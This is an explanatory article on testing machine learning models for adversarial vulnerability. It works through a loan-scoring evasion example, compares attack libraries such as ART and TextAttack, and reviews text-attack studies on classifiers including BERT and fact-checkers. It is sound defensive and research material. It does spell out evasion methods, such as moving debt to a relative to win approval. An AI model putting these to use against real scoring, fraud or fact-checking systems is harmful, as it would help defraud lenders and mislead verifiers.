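# Testing any machine learning model for vulnerability to attack, beyond neural networks and images

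## What a vulnerability assessment of a machine learning model tests

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and security firms use them to detect harmful files. Some people profit when these models make mistakes, so they have a reason to look for inputs that cause errors. A vulnerability assessment is a systematic test in which the tester attacks a model, or the larger system around it, and records which attacks succeed under stated assumptions about the attacker.

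### From loan application to decision

A bank might use a model to decide on personal loans. An applicant sends in a form and some bank statements, which together make up the object, the raw input as it exists in the world. The bank's software extracts features from the object. It divides the applicant's total debts by her income, converts her hiring date into years in the job, replaces her occupation with a numeric code and fills in whatever she left blank. The result is a feature vector, the list of numbers that the model receives. The model computes a score, and a rule converts the score into a decision, for example by approving every application above some threshold. The whole process from form to decision is called the pipeline.

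An assessor has reason to examine the whole system around the model. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, describe an assessment method from Sandia National Laboratories that covers feature engineering and the data pipeline as well as the model. They point out that thresholds are often stored in configuration files, so an intruder who edits one line there can change the decisions without touching the model. The applicant cannot write the feature vector directly. She can only edit the form, and a single edit, such as a higher declared income, changes every feature that the software computes from income. Much of the research leaves out this step. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that most academic papers attack a standalone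 model, while companies generally embed theirs in a larger system.

### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input at prediction time so that the model gives a wrong output. A changed input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, or sometimes the model's parameters, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Extraction means querying the model repeatedly to copy it or discover its internals. Inference means using the model's outputs to learn about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

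An applicant who alters her form to look more creditworthy to the bank's model is attempting evasion. A loan broker who inserts false records into the bank's loan history is poisoning the next version of the model. A rival lender might extract the scoring formula, and an employer might try to infer whether a job candidate once borrowed from the bank.

Taxonomies group attacks differently. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four names. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, and puts both extraction and inference under privacy. Some attacks fit more than one category, or none. In a backdoor attack, the attacker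 plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the model an input containing it, so the attacker needs control at both stages. An energy-latency attack only makes the model slow and expensive to run.

### The standard evasion problem

Evasion did not begin with images. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work that includes two papers of 2004 on linear spam filters; the gradient methods that made the subject famous followed in 2013. But image classifiers gave the field its usual formulation. Write $F$ for the model, $x$ for the original input and $d$ for the change. The attacker looks for a $d$ such that

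$$F(x + d) \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert d \rVert \leq \varepsilon.$$

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Three norms are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the $\ell_0$ norm is how many numbers changed. The problem as written is untargeted, meaning that any different output counts as success, while a targeted attack must produce one particular output. The two are the same for a yes-or-no decision because there is only one other output.

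For images, the norm bound keeps each pixel change small enough that a person still recognises the picture, so if the model's output changes, the new output must be a mistake. An altered loan application can't be checked by eye in this way, so the tester needs validity constraints, which are rules about which altered applications could exist.

A model with two features is enough to show the mechanics. Let $x_1$ be the applicant's debt divided by her annual income, and $x_2$ her years in the current job divided by ten. The score is

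$$s = -3x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.5,$$

and the bank approves when $s$ is at least 0. Our applicant earns 40,000 pounds, owes 20,000 and has held her job for four years. So $x = (0.5, 0.4)$, the score is −1.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the bank refuses.

The gradient of the score is the rate at which the score changes with each input number, here (−3, 2). Attack software usually follows the gradient of the model's error instead. If refusal is the correct answer and the error is the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^s)$, the error's gradient for this applicant is 0.45 times the score's, or (−1.35, 0.90). The two gradients have the same signs, which are all the attacker needs here under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, her best attack moves each number by the full 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, so $d = (-0.05, +0.05)$. The score rises by 0.05 × (3 + 2) = 0.25 to 0.05, and the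 bank approves.

The size of the smallest change that works depends on the norm. It is 0.2/5 = 0.04 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.2/√13, about 0.055, in $\ell_2$. If she may alter only one number, the smaller change is to cut $x_1$ by 0.067.

Lowering $x_1$ by 0.05 means repaying 2,000 pounds, while raising $x_2$ by 0.05 means either staying in the job another six months or lying about the start date. Both changes are the same size under the norm.

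A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so an attack needs only one step. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, but the fast gradient sign method still takes a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and moves the point back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Neither method is much use against a decision tree, because the tree's output stays constant until an input value crosses a split point, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

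### What the attacker can see

The calculation above assumed that the tester had full access to the model and could read its weights, −3 and 2. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see what the model returns, so the attack depends heavily on what that output contains.

Suppose the bank returns the score. The tester submits the original application and gets −0.2. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 gives −0.23, and raising only $x_2$ by 0.01 gives −0.18. Dividing the differences by 0.01 gives −3 and 2, which is the exact gradient, from three queries. The tester can also work out the constant 0.5 from the same three scores, and so has extracted the entire model. This is a simple example of a score-based attack. If the model has hundreds of features and a curved surface, the tester needs many more queries and gets only an estimate.

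If the bank returns only "approve" or "refuse", small changes to the application mostly produce the same refusal, and the tester learns little from them. A decision-based attack therefore starts from an approved application, say (0.2, 0.4), and repeatedly halves the distance to the refused one. The bank approves (0.35, 0.4) and (0.425, 0.4), then refuses (0.4625, 0.4). After these three queries, the tester has an approved application that differs from the original by 0.075, which is over the limit of 0.05. More halving along this line will never get below 0.067. To do better, the tester has to search sideways along the boundary between the two decisions, which takes most of the queries. Vassilev and colleagues estimate that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

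Gray-box attacks fall between the extremes, since the attacker knows some of the system. In one version, the attacker knows the features but not the parameters. This version matters for the loan model because finance is one of the fields, along with healthcare and cybersecurity, that Vassilev and colleagues single out as extracting features before training. An attacker who gets no outputs can still train a surrogate model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the target model.

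### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. The bank's might describe an applicant who wants approval, knows that lenders dislike debt, sees only the decision, can apply three times a year, and can edit her form but not her credit file. The bank would need a different threat model for a rival lender with an automated account, since a machine learning model that withstands the applicant could still fail against the rival.

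Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and asked how much access outsiders have to their models and data. Of these, 32.8% reported that third parties could query the model and see its outputs but could not access the training data or the model itself, and 25.1% said third parties had no access at all. The conditions for white-box evasion held for 4.1% of respondents, and those for black-box evasion held for 34.6%. Fewer than 100 queries were allowed by 15.6% of respondents, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed. The figures are only a rough guide for a bank, because the sample came from social media, online communities and personal contacts, a quarter of respondents left at least one of the access questions blank,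 and under 5% worked in finance or insurance. The figures also leave out employees and clients, who may have far more access.

Real attackers may not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. White-box tests are still useful for showing how the model performs in the worst case. But a successful white-box attack is little evidence of what an outsider limited to three applications a year could achieve, so an assessor who wants to know has to test that separately.

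### How this differs from a scan for software flaws

A conventional vulnerability scanner works largely by listing the software on a machine, with version numbers, and looking up each item in a catalogue of known faults. Smith and colleagues include this kind of check in their method because an outdated library can let an intruder in regardless of what the model does. They treat attacks on the model as a separate line of work.

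The two-feature loan model shows why. Its code contains no error. An attacker exploits the weights that training produced from this bank's past loans, and another bank running identical code on other data would have different weak points, so no catalogue can list them. A weak point is also hard to recognize from the numbers alone. The feature vector is the same whether the applicant really repays 2,000 pounds or moves that debt to her brother for a week, but approval may be the right decision in the first case and is a problem for the bank in the second.

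CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reaches a similar view in an analysis of disclosure policy. It finds that flaws in learned models are harder to pinpoint than ordinary software flaws, that patches often fix them only partly and reduce the model's performance, and that a flaw may exist in only one user's copy of a model. Defenders can often confirm that a software flaw exists without exploiting it, but this seems less true of learned models, so the tester has to carry out the attack.

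The outcome is an experimental result, usually the share of attacked inputs that achieved the attacker's goal with a particular attack and budget. A low rate can mean a strong model or a weak attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that looked sound under weak attacks but failed under better ones, and one paper broke 13 of them.

An objection from the other direction is that attacking a model in the laboratory ignores the conditions of its use. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue in *FRAME* that conventional risk frameworks miss attacks on learned models, while existing technical tools leave out system dependencies and whether a given attacker could mount the attack. *FRAME* combines a questionnaire about the system with success rates from published studies to produce a ranked list of risks. That seems a sensible way to decide what to test first, but success rates from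 other models can't show whether the model being tested is weak, for the same reason that there is no catalogue.

### Which models organisations use

The best count of model types comes from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformer-based models, which current chatbots use, came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees. Linear models were also among the notable types. The survey counts all uses equally, and firms rated 62% of them as low in materiality.

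The 32% figure dates from November 2024, and generative AI has spread since. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on responses from 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 75% used classical machine learning and 71% used generative AI. More firms now report using generative AI than supervised learning, when supervised learning is counted as a single technique. Participation was voluntary, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. The percentages also count firms, so a firm with one chatbot and forty credit models appears once under each heading. They therefore can't be used to update the 32%, which remains a 2024 figure for one country and one industry.

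There is less evidence on the data that models use in practice. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, which both mostly use customer and transaction records. Grosse and colleagues, whose respondents came from many industries, found that datasets used in practice often have fewer features than those used in security research.

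Gradient boosting uses gradients to train its trees, but the output of the trained model, like that of a single tree, stays constant over regions of the input and jumps between them. The standard image attack therefore has no slope to follow on gradient boosting, the most common model type in the Bank of England's survey.

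## Which models and data the existing attack libraries cover

An assessor testing a gradient-boosted credit model would rarely write the attacks from scratch, because several free Python libraries supply them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM Research, has the widest advertised coverage. Its documentation lists scikit-learn, the standard Python library for classical models, and XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which all build gradient-boosted trees. The documentation also lists support for "all data types (images, tables, audio, video, etc.)". For evasion attacks, readers can check the advertised coverage against ART's reference, which gives the kind of model that nearly every attack accepts.

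### How ART connects to a model

The tester first puts the model inside a wrapper, a small piece of code that gives every model the same basic commands. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a basic wrapper that takes an array of inputs and returns the model's predictions. If the model can supply gradients, its wrapper has extra commands that return them. A neural network's wrapper also gives access to the network's layers and the values each layer computes.

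To attack the bank's model, the tester would wrap it, choose an attack and pass in a table of refused applications, with one feature vector per row. The attack returns a table of the same shape with some of the numbers changed. The wrapper can also hold an ordinary Python function, so if the model is behind a web service, the tester can write a function that submits a row and returns the answer, and ART can attack the model through that function.

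ART started as a tool for neural networks. Version 1.0 added support for "all possible classifier models", tabular inputs and whole scikit-learn pipelines, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. A year later, the developers explained in IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* that they wanted to help companies, whose data often comes in tables. But Nicolae and colleagues, describing version 1.0, mostly assume that the input is an image with a width, a height and colour channels. The wrapper's built-in preprocessing subtracts one value and divides by another, which can rescale pixels but can't turn a hiring date into years in the job. The tester has to write that conversion into the wrapped function.

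### Counting the evasion attacks

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's reference for evasion attacks, *art.attacks.evasion*, had 56 entries on 4 June 2026. The count below sorts them by the kind of model required in each entry's signature, the line of code that lists the attack's inputs. Attacks on speech recognisers and object detectors count as neural network attacks. Two entries that accept either a classifier with gradients or an object detector count under gradients.

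| Model that the signature requires | Entries |
|---|---|
| A neural network | 25 |
| Any classifier that supplies gradients | 15 |
| Any classifier | 11 |
| One particular non-neural model | 2 |
| No type stated | 2 |
| Entry left blank | 1 |

Fifteen of the 56 attacks clearly work on images or video, including ones that paste a patch into a picture, add a laser beam to it or shift its hue. Another eight mention pixels, image frequencies, guide images or video frames in their settings or descriptions. Including them brings the total to 23, though some of the eight might run on other arrays. Three more attacks target speech recognisers, and one targets a detector of malicious Windows programs.

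The totals depend on the counting rule. ART lists the same attack separately for different neural network frameworks. Merging those entries leaves 47 attacks and raises the share that accept any classifier (11 attacks) from 20% to 23%. *AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) puts ART's total at 60 as of June 2024 but doesn't give a counting rule. The reference also omits two evasion attacks added to the code in version 1.19.0, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0*.

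Nicolae and colleagues described 18 evasion attacks in version 1.0.0 of ART. Two of those targeted a particular non-neural model: one a single scikit-learn decision tree, and the other Gaussian process classifiers, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. The list of evasion attacks has since tripled, but those are still the only two of that kind. ART also includes a method for verifying the robustness of tree ensembles, but no attack in its evasion reference specifically targets XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost.

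The bank could in principle use 26 of the 56 entries if its model is a logistic regression, which supplies gradients, but only 11 if it uses gradient boosting.

### What the eleven broad signatures are worth

An attack can accept every classifier and still be useless on most of them, and AutoAttack is the clearest example. It runs several attacks on each input, by default projected gradient descent, two automatic variants of it, DeepFool and Square Attack. All but Square Attack use gradients, which tree ensembles don't have. Square Attack needs only the model's scores, but it is designed to alter square patches of an image. Testers can give AutoAttack a different list of attacks, but the result then depends on their choice.

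ART's two universal perturbation attacks, which look for one change that works on many inputs, have the same weakness. They rely on another attack to find the change, by default DeepFool or the fast gradient method. The untargeted version offers twelve attacks to choose from, but the reference lists only two as accepting any classifier.

ZOO and the virtual adversarial method estimate the model's gradients from small changes to the input. On tree models, these changes can be too small to affect the score. Suppose the bank's gradient-boosted model splits on the debt ratio at 0.45 and 0.52, and our applicant is at 0.5. ZOO's default step is 0.0001, so it compares the scores at about 0.4999 and 0.5001, which are identical. The estimated gradient is therefore zero, which gives the attack no direction to move in. A step of 0.06 would cross a split in either direction and reveal a difference in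 score, but the tester has to know to change the setting. The virtual adversarial method's default step is even smaller, at one millionth.

By default, GeoDA and SimBA change an image's frequency components, the wave-like patterns used in image compression. Loan application data has no such patterns because the order of its columns is arbitrary. SimBA can also be set to change individual pixels, and that mode might work on individual columns.

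That leaves the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. All three need only the model's final label, and their documented settings don't assume that the input is an image, so they are the natural place to start with a gradient-boosted model. They also need many queries. Sign-OPT's default limit is 20,000 for an untargeted attack, and the reference recommends 40,000 for a targeted one. The bank's own testers can run that many queries, but the applicant who may apply only three times a year can't.

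A single realistic adversarial example is enough to show a weakness, so having only three usable attacks out of 56 matters mainly when all three fail. A tester could try dozens of other attacks on a neural network before concluding that it was hard to fool, but would run out much sooner with gradient boosting. These judgements are based on the documented default settings, and an experienced tester could get more out of several of the eleven attacks by adjusting those settings.

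### What happens to a table

Default settings can work badly on tabular data even when the attack suits the model. ART's fast gradient method has a default limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 on the change to each feature, which is reasonable for pixels rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a loan table that stores income in pounds, the same limit would let the attack change income by only 30 pence but cut a debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.2.

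ART lets a tester specify which features may change, and in some attacks by how much, but not a rule that links one feature to another. The fast gradient method and projected gradient descent accept a separate $\varepsilon$ for each feature. Some attacks, including HopSkipJump, take a mask that freezes chosen features, so the tester could protect everything that comes from the applicant's credit file. The reference lists no mask for the boundary attack or Sign-OPT. The wrapper also records minimum and maximum values.

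One attack in the list, LowProFool, is designed specifically for tables. It weights each feature by importance, measured by default as correlation with the outcome, so that it favors changes an expert would be less likely to notice. But it needs the model's gradients, so it can't run on gradient boosting.

The attack on Windows malware detectors illustrates what full support for a data type involves. It changes only bytes that can change without breaking the program: extra bytes at the end of the file, unused space between sections, a newly inserted section, or parts of an old header. It leaves alone that header's first two bytes, which identify the format, and its four-byte pointer to the next header. Someone had to work out these rules and code them by hand for one file format. The attack also requires a neural network that reads raw bytes, so a team whose malware detector uses boosted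 trees can't apply it directly.

### Six other libraries

Foolbox and CleverHans are older research libraries for attacking neural networks. AdvSecureNet, a newer library by Catal and Günther, is built for image models in PyTorch, a major neural network framework. TextAttack covers models that process text. Microsoft's Counterfit provides a command line for running other libraries' attacks, and HEART extends ART.

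| Library | Models | Data | Access its attacks need | Custom constraints | State of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Any, through wrappers; most attacks need gradients or a neural network | Numeric arrays, images above all | Gradients, scores or labels | Ranges, frozen features and per-feature limits, in some attacks | Latest release July 2025, as of June 2026 |
| Foolbox | Neural networks | Mainly images | Mostly gradients; some label-only | Norm and range limits | Last contribution 2024, as of June 2024; 2026 unconfirmed |
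| CleverHans | Neural networks | Mainly images | Mostly gradients | Norm and range limits | Last contribution 2023, as of June 2024; 2026 unconfirmed |
| TextAttack | Text models | Text | Mostly scores or labels | Yes, for text | 2026 unconfirmed |
| Counterfit | Any that answers queries | Images, text, numeric features | Scores or labels | No | 2026 unconfirmed |
| AdvSecureNet | PyTorch networks | Images | Gradients, scores or labels | None described | Active in June 2024; 2026 unconfirmed |
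| HEART | PyTorch image classifiers in all its evasion examples | Images | Scores or labels, in its documented evasion attacks | Frozen features, in HopSkipJump | 2026 unconfirmed |

The maintenance column is the least reliable. Its June 2024 dates come from Catal and Günther, who were promoting a competing library, AdvSecureNet. They marked Foolbox as no longer actively maintained even though their table shows a contribution to it that year, and they don't explain their criterion. AdvSecureNet had only one contributor at that point, which is a risk for anyone who plans to depend on it.

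People still seem to use ART, but its developers now seem to update it slowly. According to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, version 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, was still the latest in June 2026, and users and automated systems had downloaded the library 27,716 times in the previous 30 days. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, an entry in an automated catalogue of research code, dates the last change to the code to 12 December 2025.

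An attack's type signature can be broader than its documented examples. HEART's version of HopSkipJump accepts a classifier of type "Any", which is even broader than ART's wording, but every worked example in HEART's evasion documentation, including the one for HopSkipJump, attacks the same kind of image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. HopSkipJump itself doesn't require images, so a tester with a tabular model would probably do better to use ART's version directly.

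### Counterfit's two limits

Counterfit has the most practical aim of the six libraries. It selects attacks and tunes their settings so that a security team can test a model without being expert in the research. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *URET* that it handles more kinds of input than traditional attacks do, because it borrows black-box attacks from ART and text attacks from TextAttack. They also identify two limits that come with the borrowed attacks. They were presenting a rival toolkit, so they had a reason to look for faults. Their criticism of ART is harder to attribute to rivalry, because most of them work at IBM Research, where ART was developed, and one of them, Ian Molloy, co-wrote the ART paper.

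Counterfit changes feature vectors, but a real attacker has to submit the object that the features describe. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a tester can sometimes work back from the changed features to such an object, provided the features are interpretable. If an attack lowers the applicant's debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.45, the tester can see that the applicant would have to repay 2,000 pounds or declare an income of about 44,400. This may be impossible with a program file, because a detector might summarise the file in hundreds of statistics, and there may be no working program with the statistics that the attack produces.

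Counterfit also can't enforce custom rules or dependencies between features. Suppose the bank's feature vector contains income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. An attack can cut the ratio to 0.45 but leave income at 40,000 and debt at 20,000, which give a ratio of 0.5. The model may well approve this vector, but the bank's pipeline could never produce it, so the result doesn't show what an applicant could do.

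A tester can get around part of this with ART's function wrapper. If the wrapped function takes income and debt and computes the ratio itself, the three numbers are always consistent. For a rule such as "years in the job can't exceed years since leaving school", the function could return a refusal whenever an application breaks it, and a label-only attack would count that as a failed attempt. But this wastes queries and gives the attack no information about how to satisfy the rule. The workaround is reasonable for a few simple rules, but with dozens of them the attack could use most of its queries on impossible applications.

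Eykholt and colleagues say that both ART and TextAttack lack constraints. This seems too strong for TextAttack, which lets users constrain the altered text, for instance its grammar or its similarity to the original. Those constraints don't help with tabular data such as loan records, though.

### Why neural networks and images came first

To train a neural network, software calculates how the error changes with each weight, working backwards from the output through every layer. Continuing the calculation back to the input takes little extra computation and gives the gradient that an evasion attack needs. The usual training methods for random forests and boosted trees produce no equivalent gradient.

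For images, the gradient can be computed all the way back to the original picture. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a picture and its feature vector have almost the same structure, since both are arrays of numbers, and that common preparation steps such as shifting and rotating are differentiable, so the gradient can pass through them. In most other pipelines, the gradient calculation stops at feature extraction. For example, an applicant's job title doesn't vary continuously, so no gradient can pass from its numeric code back to the words on the form.

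Pixels are also unusually easy to alter. They are all the same kind of number on the same scale. Eykholt and colleagues describe them as continuous and independent, though "independent" is slightly too strong because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Any combination of pixel values is still an image, so an attack can change each pixel separately. A loan application, by contrast, mixes amounts, dates, categories and yes-or-no answers, and many combinations make no sense.

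Shared image datasets probably reinforced the habit by making tools easy to compare. Catal and Günther, for example, timed the same 20-step version of projected gradient descent in six libraries, using one network design and CIFAR-10. The times ranged from 3.05 to 11.0 minutes, and ART was the slowest. To compare libraries on loan data in the same way, developers would first have to agree on a public dataset, a set of features, which features an applicant can change, and how much money or effort each change would take. Developers can show that a new library works much more easily with CIFAR-10.

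Version 1.20.0 of ART added support for newer YOLO models, which find objects in images, and a robustness score that uses generative models, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. It also dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two ageing neural network frameworks that ART's front page still listed as supported afterwards. None of these changes concerns tables or language models, so they don't suggest that support for tables has stalled because of the recent boom in language models.

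The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) covers "all four modalities", meaning text, image, video and audio. It leaves out tables, but this is weak evidence about where tool builders spend their time, because the survey is about models that combine several media. ART's history is stronger evidence. Its developers opened the library to every kind of classifier in version 1.0, but almost all the attacks they added after that were for neural networks.

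## What has to be specified before any attack can run

The bank wants to know whether an applicant it should refuse can get approved by changing things within her control. An assessor can state this question without mentioning pixels, gradients or neural networks.

### The problem in general form

Let $z$ be the object, $y$ its correct label and $P$ the whole pipeline. The pipeline starts out right, so $P(z) = y$. The attacker applies permitted transformations $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k$ one after another, which gives

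$$z' = t_k(\ldots t_2(t_1(z))).$$

The attack succeeds if

$$P(z') \neq y, \qquad V(z, z') = 1, \qquad C(z, z') \leq B,$$

and if the attacker finds $z'$ with at most $Q$ queries to the pipeline. The validity check $V$ returns 1 when the changed object could exist in the real domain and 0 when it couldn't. The cost $C$ measures what the change takes in money, effort or risk of discovery, and the budget $B$ is the most the attacker can spend.

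The correct label of $z'$ must also remain $y$. If the changes make the applicant a good risk, the bank is right to approve her, and the test has found no weakness.

The applicant from the two-feature model earns 40,000 pounds, owes 20,000 and has a score of −0.2. Her brother will take over up to 3,000 pounds of her debt until the loan arrives. The only transformation is to move 1,000 pounds of debt to him, and the validity check is that the debt on the form matches her bank statements. The cost is the total moved, $B$ is 3,000 pounds, and $Q$ is 3 because she may apply three times a year. She applies after each move. Her scores are −0.125, −0.05 and 0.025, and the bank approves the third application. She is still as poor a risk as before, because she will take the debt back next month. The attack did not require a gradient, a norm or access to her scores.

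| Part | Who usually supplies it | Loan application | Standard image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object $z$ and label $y$ | Model owner | An application the bank rightly refused | A correctly classified picture |
| Transformations | Domain expert, though a tool may offer common ones | Move 1,000 pounds of debt to a relative | Add a number to each pixel |
| Validity check $V$ | Domain expert | Form and statements agree | Every pixel stays within its range |
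| Cost $C$ and budget $B$ | Domain expert and model owner, from the threat model | Total moved, at most 3,000 pounds | Norm of the change, at most $\varepsilon$ |
| Query limit $Q$ | Model owner | Three applications | None, if the tester holds the model |
| Search method | Tool | Move, apply, repeat | Projected gradient descent |

The image formula follows from the last column. If the object is the array that the model reads, $P$ is the model $F$. If the only transformation is to add $d$, and the cost is the norm of $d$, the conditions become $F(x + d) \neq F(x)$ and $\lVert d \rVert \leq \varepsilon$. The gradient appears only in the row for the search method, because it is one way to find a successful change and is not part of the definition of success.

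In the image formula, the norm bound is the budget and also stands in for the condition that the label stays the same. For other kinds of data, the tester has to specify the budget and the label condition separately.

### TextAttack's four parts

Testers of text models met this problem early because they can't add a small number such as 0.05 to a word, as they can to a pixel value. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits every attack on a text model into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. In its example, a sentiment classifier rates the review "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the rating to negative with 100% confidence.

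In that attack, the goal function tests whether the predicted class has changed. The transformation takes a word and returns a list of possible synonyms. The constraints reject a synonym if, for instance, it is a different part of speech or changes the sentence too much. The search method determines which words to try and in what order.

The search in this example comes from an attack called TextFooler. It first ranks the words by importance, measured by how much the classifier's score changes when each word is deleted on its own. Starting with the most important word, it uses the transformation to generate candidates, discards those that fail a constraint, runs the model on the rest and keeps the best. It repeats this for each following word until the goal function is satisfied or no words remain.

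The search needs a list of candidates, a yes or no from each constraint and a number that measures progress towards the goal. It doesn't use the meaning of the words or the purpose of the model. A researcher who wants to attack a translation model can therefore keep TextFooler's search, transformation and constraints, and write only a new goal function, such as one that requires every word of the translation to change. Eight of the sixteen published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in TextAttack use some version of this search. The transformation could also be a non-text edit, such as "move 1,000 pounds of debt", but a search that ranks words would then need a new way to rank the possible edits.

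The four parts fit the general problem with two adjustments. TextAttack's constraints include both validity rules, such as a grammar check, and budgets, such as a maximum number of changed words. It helps to separate them because a domain expert sets the validity rules, while the budgets come from the threat model. The four parts also don't include a query limit, so a tester has to add $Q$.

Separating the search from the constraints also shows whether an attack succeeds because its search is better or because its constraints are looser. TextFooler had higher reported success rates than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects altered texts over many generations. But TextFooler accepted word swaps with a similarity score as low as 0.5, while the older attack required at least 0.75. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and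 colleagues (2020) ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints on 1,000 film reviews. The genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser constraints.

The genetic search also needed 3,226 queries on average, while TextFooler's needed 77. An attacker limited to 100 queries would do better with TextFooler, so the tester can't say which search is better without first fixing the query limit $Q$.

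Newer work shows the same dependence on the attacker's budget. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares several attacks on a text classifier with 76.8% accuracy on unaltered texts. An attack called A2T cut accuracy to 44.3% with about 16 queries. GAversary, a genetic attack, cut it to 5.8%, but used about 92 queries and changed roughly one and a half times as many words. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how many queries and word changes each attack used.

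A small search can also make a defence look better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports attacks on a retrieval model, which finds documents that match a query, before and after training meant to make it resist attack. The training seemed to help a great deal against a search that kept 8 candidate texts at a time and tried 8 variants of each for up to 128 steps. The improvement looked much smaller against a search with 16 candidates, 16 variants and up to 512 steps, which can try sixteen times as many texts.

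### Text: synonyms that change the meaning

TextFooler changed a classifier's label for a favourable film review to unfavourable by replacing "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The new label is hard to call a mistake, because a reader who took "baffling" and "sappy" at face value would probably agree with it.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's word swaps preserved the meaning of the text. The average was 3.28, below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that they had proposed. They then raised the minimum similarity to the original to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 85.0–95.1% across five datasets to 5.3–14.8%.

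Nearly all of that fall came from the similarity thresholds. Removing only the threshold for swapped words raised success again, to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar checker made almost no difference. BERT's apparent robustness therefore depended mainly on one number in the validity check. The stricter rules probably also rejected some harmless swaps, so the low figures may understate how vulnerable BERT is.

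An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label, though. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. The reverse happens more often in sentiment analysis, where a review can lose much of its meaning and still be favourable.

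Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether altered reviews keep their original label. They showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For TextFooler, which did poorly on preserving meaning, it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered reviews. Preserving the label matters more than preserving meaning in an evasion test of a sentiment classifier.

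In fact-checking, an attack has less room to alter the text, because changing one date or name can make a false claim true. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, attacked a model that had already been trained against adversarial examples. On the fact-checking dataset they fooled it almost every time, and the altered texts averaged 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals. Human judges assessed a subset of the attack's texts, almost all of them aimed at that model, and found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues blame their transformation, in which a language model proposed words that fitted the sentence, because an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The attack could also delete words, which probably caused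 much of the nonsense.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how much this kind of error inflates success rates. They had language models rewrite false claims so that an automatic verifier, which compares each claim with a fixed piece of evidence, would no longer reject them. One false claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010. A rewrite gave the correct year, 2007, and the verifier did not reject it. The usual success rate counts this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite no longer makes the false claim.

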